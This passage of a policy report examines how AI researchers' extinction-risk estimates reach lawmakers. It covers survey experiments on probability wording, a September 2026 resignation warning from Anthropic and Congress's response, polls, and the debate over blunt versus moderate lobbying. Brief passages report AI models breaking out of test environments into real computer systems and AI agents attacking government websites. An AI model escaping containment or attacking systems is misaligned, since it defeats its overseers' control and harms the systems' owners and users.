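So a member of the public who reads that a disaster is "very unlikely" will probably imagine a higher chance than the IPCC's 10 per cent or less. Kent could still be right to worry that such words sound dismissive, because someone can put the chance at 20 per cent and still conclude that nobody need act. Officials may read the words more accurately than the public, though the example of Kent's own board is not encouraging. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same year as Kent's essay, reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

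Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers make officials overconfident. They gave 208 students at the US National War College, mostly military officers, three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Half the versions expressed probabilities in phrases such as "likely", and half used equivalents such as "65 percent". Participants rated their support for each proposal, and for waiting until they had more information, on seven-point scales. If numbers created false confidence, they should have raised support for the proposals, but support was 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

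A second group of 199 officials saw only the hostage rescue. Their average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. Their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among 1,458 people recruited online, numbers lowered support for the proposals by 0.45 points. Percentages may make officials more cautious, and nothing here suggests that they make officials reckless. In AI policy, though, caution doesn't obviously favour either side, because an official could see either a new restriction or leaving companies alone as the risky option.

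When officials made their own estimates, those who answered in percentages had average Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used words, mainly because they chose more extreme probabilities. Among the more accurate half of participants, there was no significant difference.

Another fear is that people will stop trusting a speaker who admits to uncertainty. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Participants saw statistics on subjects such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw the bare figure, some saw it with a range, and some read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the online experiments, the changes in trust, in standard deviations, were:

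| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Explicit verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

On the BBC site, giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which used Covid-19 figures and 10,519 people, reports that a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

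This suggests that a researcher who says "10 per cent, but it could be anything from 2 to 30" may lose less trust than one who says "10 per cent, but that's very uncertain". The evidence is indirect, because the participants were members of the public rather than officials, and the statistics were about the present. Statisticians had also calculated the ranges from data, whereas a range around an extinction estimate is itself a judgement.

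The largest recent study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), tested officials' own judgement. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about world affairs were true. Statements to which they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words, since statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. Most participants would have scored better by giving every statement a 50 per cent chance.

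Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. He split 280 questions into opposite versions, asking some officials whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram and others whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to about 100 per cent, but they came to 110. Officials may therefore put the risk of AI escaping human control higher if they are asked for that chance than if they are asked for the chance that people will stay in control. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). The surveys tested quick intuitions, however, and officials normally take longer over real decisions.

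No published experiment appears to have given officials or legislators an AI risk figure and measured their response. Friedman and colleagues used military operations, where nothing as improbable or severe as extinction was at stake, so their results may not carry over to AI risk. The reaction in Congress to researchers' extinction odds in September 2026 is in some ways more direct evidence, but no comparison group heard the same warning in words. A useful study could give legislative aides one AI scenario with the risk stated as "10 per cent", "1 in 10" or "very unlikely", and ask which measures they would support.

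### What official estimates have that a personal credence lacks

When a researcher tells a senator that their p(doom) is 10 per cent, the senator can ask only the researcher to defend it. In the British risk assessment, each risk belongs to a department, which has to assess its likelihood and impact and answer experts who challenge the scores. The departments also answer an agreed question about how likely a "reasonable worst-case scenario" is to happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for attacks. Researchers often give a p(doom) without an agreed event or period.

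Official estimates also separate the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in that judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 50 per cent forecast of a coup. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them.

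This makes a large difference to a figure as poorly supported as the risk of extinction from AI. A British analyst who accepted the 10 per cent could write "highly unlikely" and add a rating of low confidence. The IPCC would probably give no likelihood, since it generally uses likelihood terms only when confidence is high, according to *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*. Kent would have written only "possible" if his readers had let him, but he complained that officials asked "what are you paid for, anyway?" when analysts said something was impossible to estimate.

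When his office gave in, it tried to keep the warnings attached to the numbers. It once had to produce tables dividing a foreign power's future nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office printed a notice across the tables in red forbidding their use without the cautionary text, a safeguard that a p(doom) in a headline lacks.

Christiano admitted that his numbers could change from day to day, but under ICD 203 an agency should explain how a major judgement differs from its previous one and what new information or reasoning led to the change. Each agency reviews a selection of its reports against the standards, and analysts who suspect political interference can complain to an ombudsman.

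These procedures make an estimate easier to question but don't guarantee that it's right. Responsible institutions produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq and expressed confidence in its judgements, but analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. An agreed question can even contribute to this kind of error. Friedman suggests that focusing on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made analysts too ready to answer yes, and that it would have been better to estimate the chances of each possible use of the tubes side by side.

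## What happened when AI researchers stated extinction odds publicly?

The best evidence of how legislators respond to extinction odds comes from September 2026, when a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned on X that AI could kill everyone. A senior colleague still at the company agreed and gave a probability. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

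### Warnings from 2023 to spring 2026

Politicians had heard such warnings for years, usually without odds. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 25 July that year Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and mostly gave timelines. Amodei said AI might help many more people make biological weapons within two or three years. Bengio worried that human-level AI might be only five years away. Bengio also came closest to giving a probability. He guessed that the right regulation could make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but he didn't say how likely it was without it.

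Russell said a proper number would require understanding AI as well as engineers understand nuclear reactors. Nuclear regulators, he said, once required designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and now require once in 10 million. They can set such a standard because engineers understand the materials and designs, but he thought the equivalent understanding of AI was in its infancy. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised a more political doubt when he asked, "will Congress actually do anything?"

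When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom) in 2023, she said about 15 per cent and called herself an optimist. She kept the job until the administration changed in January 2025, and her opponents mostly attacked her record on mergers. Her answer seems to have done her little harm, and it had no obvious effect on policy.

At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) includes no odds from any of the experts. Two weeks later, Senator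 Bernie Sanders livestreamed a panel of American and Chinese researchers from the Capitol. *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the panel as a warning of an existential risk to humanity.

### The posts of 8 September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. Coxon, 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The passages that news outlets quoted don't include a probability.

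According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he also complained that many senior people in the industry "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. Some of these colleagues answered this claim the same night.

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who, according to Fortune (2026), leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

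Hubinger had done nothing unusual by the norms of research. Someone had made a claim about what he and his colleagues believed, and he confirmed it, gave his own estimate and admitted the weakest point in his employer's position. But Axios reported that many people saw the post as either "a nightmare communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing.

Christiano, whose 50 per cent estimate was still associated with him when he joined the government in 2024, described the risk this time without giving a number. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was hard to dismiss as an alarmist because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight*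 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

### Reactions in Washington

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously" (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had sponsored the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". British politicians also called for action, and a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

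Many lawmakers proposed policies they already favoured. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Nathaniel Moran, his Republican partner on the bill, was calmer, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. Senator Ruben Gallego publicly proposed a newer idea, a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had pitched in private. Some members disliked it because it might take work from their own committees.

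A senior Democrat, the ranking member of a committee (its most senior member from the minority party), told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that anyone who arrived with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". Many researchers fear this reaction when they speak to politicians, and the remark is direct evidence for that fear, though it comes from a single lawmaker. Coxon had offered no odds, so the lawmaker was reacting to the prediction itself. The lawmaker also agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it could "do that work for me".

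House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. But in the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was already working on an AI safety bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns.

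The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that he also said the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company and would finish by the end of the month.

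### Marketing, distraction and expertise

Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, so many people suspected the warning was a sales pitch. On this theory, a company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful, and may win regulation that keeps smaller competitors out. Coxon replied in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

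That defends Coxon but not Hubinger or Marks, who still worked there. A better defence of them is that Coxon, not the company, chose the day, and that admitting to having no plan for controlling superintelligence is unlikely to reassure investors. Prominent AI researchers had also been giving similar odds for years before anyone was selling Anthropic shares to the public. The company could still benefit from the attention, whatever its employees intended.

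Lennard (2026) raised another objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. After Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown, she argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her suspicion about the timing is reasonable, but there is little sign that talk of extinction crowded out everything else in Congress. The one AI-related bill that Johnson was bringing to a vote dealt with data centres.

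In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that few journalists examined where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He has a point about Coxon. Someone who trains models for a living has good evidence about how fast they are improving, but no special evidence about whether they will kill everyone. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was different, because it concerned his own job and he was well placed to know.

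A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

### Bills and briefings up to December

Companies also saw an opportunity. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and campaign groups were already commenting on the draft bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Her sources thought that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which is much narrower than human extinction.

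Sanders had scheduled a private one-hour briefing for senators on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists Hinton, the campaigner Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra as the speakers. Public hearings followed, including Kokotajlo's in the Senate and Turner's in New York.

The main federal proposals had reached these stages by early December:

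| Proposal | First public | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan): independent audits and transparency reports for large developers | July | Trahan had revised it; not law |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause in advanced AI (Sanders and Casar) | 3 September | Introduced; not law |
| Bill on catastrophic risks (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Known to be in draft by 10 September | Not among the three major proposals in Transformer's December survey |
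| MONITOR Act (Schiff): government approval before the release of an advanced model | By December | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | By December | Discussion draft |

Transformer's survey, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), says the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. That power would go much further than CAISI's current voluntary testing.

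Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act more than six weeks before Coxon resigned (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Sanders made his announcement five days before the resignation (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The posts may have sped up these bills or helped inspire later ones, but no published account shows that they changed a clause or persuaded a particular legislator.

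In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI. The researchers' public statements may have contributed less to this than it seems, because newspapers had been reporting plans for talks between the two governments since August.

### What the polls can show

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in 2026. Jain ran the earliest of the surveys below, polling 3,008 registered voters for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The other two came after the posts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll.

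| Date | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Published 30 September | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Each survey question was easier to agree with than the one before, so we can't tell from the large apparent rise in agreement whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still see a moderate risk of it, and someone who sees only a small risk can still be somewhat concerned.

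A better test is a repeated poll question. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March. But that question isn't about extinction, so fears of extinction could have grown without affecting the answer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does track extinction, but its trend covers the three years since 2023, so it can't isolate the effect of one week in September. Over those years the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44.

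The polls are more informative about what people wanted done. In the Politico survey, 48 per cent preferred to pause AI development and 31 per cent to continue it. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed the companies down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and in October Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent thought it was moving too fast.

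It is less clear how much they cared. Before the posts, only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's survey ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI could end humanity but left it out of their top two. Legislators may act on AI if they expect to lose votes over it, but they have little reason to hurry when many voters fear AI but rank it below the cost of living.

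### The number, the speaker and the resignation

Earlier warnings had some of the same features. Lichtenberg (2026) compares several of these warnings in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and Amodei's 2025 estimate is a useful addition.

| Warning | Left the company | Odds reported | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | Yes | 10–20% | Made through the press |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes | None | 6.1 million |
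| Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | No | 25% | Made through the press |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | None | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Yes | Over 10%, from Hubinger | Over 150 million in two days |

Resigning was clearly not enough to draw a large response. Leike had been one of the most senior safety researchers at OpenAI, but his post drew about a twenty-fifth as many views as Coxon's. Giving odds wasn't enough either. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a figure more than twice Hubinger's minimum, though it covered any outcome that went very badly. Hinton had resigned, given odds and had more scientific standing than anyone at Anthropic, but Congress had done little in response by 2026.

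The 10 per cent figure may have mattered more to journalists than to politicians. It shocked the *Newsnight* presenter, and Reuters and Axios both reported it. But Solender, whose report covers the reaction in Congress most fully, quoted Hubinger's belief that AI could kill all humans and left out the figure. None of the lawmakers he quoted mentioned a percentage. Perhaps hearing that AI "could kill all humans" from somebody whose job is to prevent it was alarming enough that the odds added little.

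Hubinger's position probably mattered more. According to Axios, his support made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport also says he found the replies from serving staff more shocking than the resignation. Coxon and Hubinger made up for each other's weaknesses as witnesses. Coxon was junior but had given up his shares and could not easily be accused of protecting the company, while Hubinger was still on the payroll but was senior and well informed. No serving head of alignment publicly agreed with Leike or Sharma the same night. However, nobody has published hourly figures for Coxon's post, so it's impossible to say how widely it would have spread without Hubinger.

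The audience had also changed, since a politician who had thought of runaway AI as science fiction in 2023 now had a recent break-in to compare it with. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Hawley, three years after wondering whether Congress would do anything, wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and called its conduct "reckless". In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Sanders cited the incidents when he demanded a pause in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*.

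Some of the shift began even earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), written in July, dates a remarkable change in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Campaigners had already been briefing lawmakers for years. The partisan pattern of the response also began earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 per cent.

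Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres, which turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. That could explain why Sharma's warning in February got so much less attention than Coxon's. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and may start with something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first. If that happened here, some of the difference between Coxon's 150 million views and Sharma's one million was luck, and another researcher who copied Coxon's method would probably get less attention than Coxon did.

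The coming election made it politically safe for members of Congress to sound alarmed. Voters distrusted AI companies, and with four days left in the House calendar, nobody could expect Congress to pass anything before the election. Many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio called regulating it "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt.

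## Does a blunt warning or a moderate message work better with lawmakers?

When Coxon resigned, he complained that senior people in AI chose their words to sound sensible. Many people who lobby for AI safety do this because they worry that a lawmaker who hears about extinction in the first five minutes will stop listening. They talk about cyberattacks or biological weapons instead. Others think this caution has wasted years, and that lawmakers would have acted sooner if someone had told them plainly what the danger was.

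### What counts as moderation

People in this dispute often treat several different acts as one. Take Asha, the imaginary researcher who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. Her greatest worry is losing control of AI, and she has half an hour with a senator's aide.

| Act | What Asha might do |
|---|---|
| Saying something false | Tell the aide that she isn't worried about extinction |
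| Leaving out her main concern | Talk only about biological weapons |
| Choosing what to say first | Start with biological weapons and reach loss of control after 15 minutes |
| Choosing a tone | Say calmly that AI could kill everyone, and offer to explain why she thinks so |

The serious disagreement is over whether it is acceptable to leave out the main concern, since hardly anyone defends lying. Asha can describe a terrifying risk politely and still be candid. She can also start with biological weapons, as long as she gets to her main concern before the meeting ends.

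An omission can come close to a falsehood, though. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). A speaker tells a lawmaker that AI risk deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". If the speaker privately thinks the danger is substantial, the statement may be true, but it will mislead the lawmaker about what the speaker believes. The same statement would be candid from someone who thought the chance was small.

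A speaker's job also affects what they can fairly omit. A tester at UK AISI who reports a model's scores without adding a p(doom) misleads nobody, because everyone knows that reporting scores is a tester's job. But Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the British campaign group ControlAI, thinks that people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. He applies this standard to government institutes too, which is hard to reconcile with the Civil Service Code.

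### Soares's case for bluntness

Soares wants people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. His advice is about what they say, not how they say it. In his example of how to do this, the speaker tells a senator "you don't have to agree with me", states the danger as he understands it, and suggests working together where their interests overlap.

Soares has two main reasons. The first is that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. A speaker who remembers that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share the concern can discuss it as an ordinary serious problem. The second is that a mild proposal makes an extreme warning look insincere. People who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask companies to file annual reports, so a politician who hears both may find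 the message "fishy", as Soares puts it, and suspect another motive.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were "much bigger than that" and included superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had avoided raising a concern the official already had. Soares doesn't name the official, and he admits that people sometimes tell him politicians only say what they think their supporters want to hear.

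His better evidence is the response to the book, which doesn't soften its message. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They had only distant connections to others they approached, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost all of these people thought the issue was at least important, and most gave a solid endorsement.

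Soares openly acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama mostly went unanswered, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to do so in public. The argument is about elected officials, so the evidence is weakest for the group that matters most. A campaigner who favours moderation could even cite their silence as support, since it suggests that a politician can accept the blunt message and still think it too risky to repeat in public.

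People disagree about bluntness less than it first appears. One commenter on the essay said it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't, because people then feel unable to object. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. Another commenter rejected the book's thesis but supported the advice about shame. On this view, someone who thinks only that the risk is real and neglected should say so with as little embarrassment as someone who accepts the thesis.

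### Do lawmakers lack information?

Alfour says a campaign has to get a lawmaker's attention, inform them, persuade them and then find something they can do. He thinks policy organisations worry about respectability and the Overton window because they believe persuasion is the difficult step. In his experience it is "literally the easiest", because lawmakers don't want to die either. Most of those his colleagues meet haven't heard of superintelligence or the warnings about it.

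Akash Wasil had already found something similar in Washington. In May and June 2023, while working at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, he held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, which he described under the username Orpheus in a published dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He had expected the staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction, but they were grateful to anyone who would explain what a language model was, and some said they were quite worried about "SkyNet-like AIs".

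But few of the staffers planned to do anything. Many were glad that someone else was working on the problem and did not expect their own member of Congress to take it up. In about 10 per cent of offices, staff said their member was interested enough to consider introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. This fits Alfour's claim that lawmakers lack information, but it suggests that getting them to act is much harder than getting them concerned. Alfour would mostly agree, since he also lists action as a bottleneck.

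Wasil's meetings did not test a blunt warning, because he usually introduced his subject as "global security risks from advanced AI" and included loss of control in a longer list of threats. It was rarely his main point, but in the terms of Asha's meeting, he only chose the order of his points and omitted nothing. He later wrote that if he did it again he would probably emphasise loss of control more, and that he would bring draft legislation because many staffers asked for it.

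He also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never say that a meeting had lowered their opinion of AI safety. This warning applies to any campaign that judges its meetings by how they felt.

### ControlAI's results in Britain

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement, which gives a firmer measure of its results. It began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024, with no contacts among them and about three full-time staff to brief them. The fullest assessment of the campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers who were briefed and had not already supported the campaign went on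 to sign.

That rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started, and there must have been quite a few. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, a rate of 48.5 per cent would give about 78 signatures, well short of the total of 125. The assessors attribute 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. So the briefings can't explain all the signatures, though some other signatories may have signed because of what they read in ControlAI's emails.

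These numbers come from ControlAI, and the assessors are not independent of it. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose all this as a potential conflict of interest. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

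They reached this conclusion partly by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and found its speed of recruitment at or near the top. Much of its lead depends on who is counted. Some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
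|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (AI regulation) | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI's pace is still respectable. Superintelligence was new to most MPs, while most of the British public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. The 412 MPs who supported The Big Ask did so by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little, although that campaign ended with the Climate Change Act.

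ControlAI has not given some lawmakers a milder briefing and compared the results. Perhaps half of those who signed would also have done so after a milder half-hour briefing about cyberattacks. But talking about extinction clearly did not put everyone off, as some experts had predicted it would. According to Alfour, they had told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction or superintelligence and recommended "current issues" instead.

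The statement is also milder than the briefings. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories say that Nobel laureates, scientists and company bosses "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, without saying that they agree. The signatories themselves claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its existing promise of binding regulation. A lawmaker could sign the statement without believing that extinction was at all likely. ControlAI's early success is therefore evidence for giving a blunt warning and then making a modest request, a combination that Soares would expect to seem suspicious.

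### Is a signature a priority?

Critics also doubt that signing means much. In early 2026, when about 35 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, one critic pointed out that 33 had signed a motion about chatbots that posed as therapists or formed intimate relationships with children. It may not be hard to get 35 MPs to sign a statement of concern about AI. The critic then looked up five signatories at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The other four had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and data centres.

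Several signatories have since taken up the issue in Parliament, which suggests they didn't sign just out of politeness. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, quotes Lord Fairfax thanking ControlAI for help with his speech in one of them, and Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened the other. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that in November Lake was to open the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

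On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Within three days, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This request was much bolder than the original statement.

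The government refused, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was still open to narrower measures on national security. Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. At the Labour Party conference in late September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading AI model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought he was overstating what the law says.

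Backbenchers can sign statements and make speeches, but ministers make the decisions, and ControlAI has had little access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, while ControlAI had about one.

Burnham's language has become more urgent. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 30 November he called for a G20 agreement in 2027. ControlAI's signatories had asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency in this way. But by then he had also seen Coxon's resignation, attacks by AI agents on government websites in three countries, and a cyberattack on Britain's pensions ministry that he said AI had assisted. Any of these could have influenced him more than a letter.

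### The case for moderation

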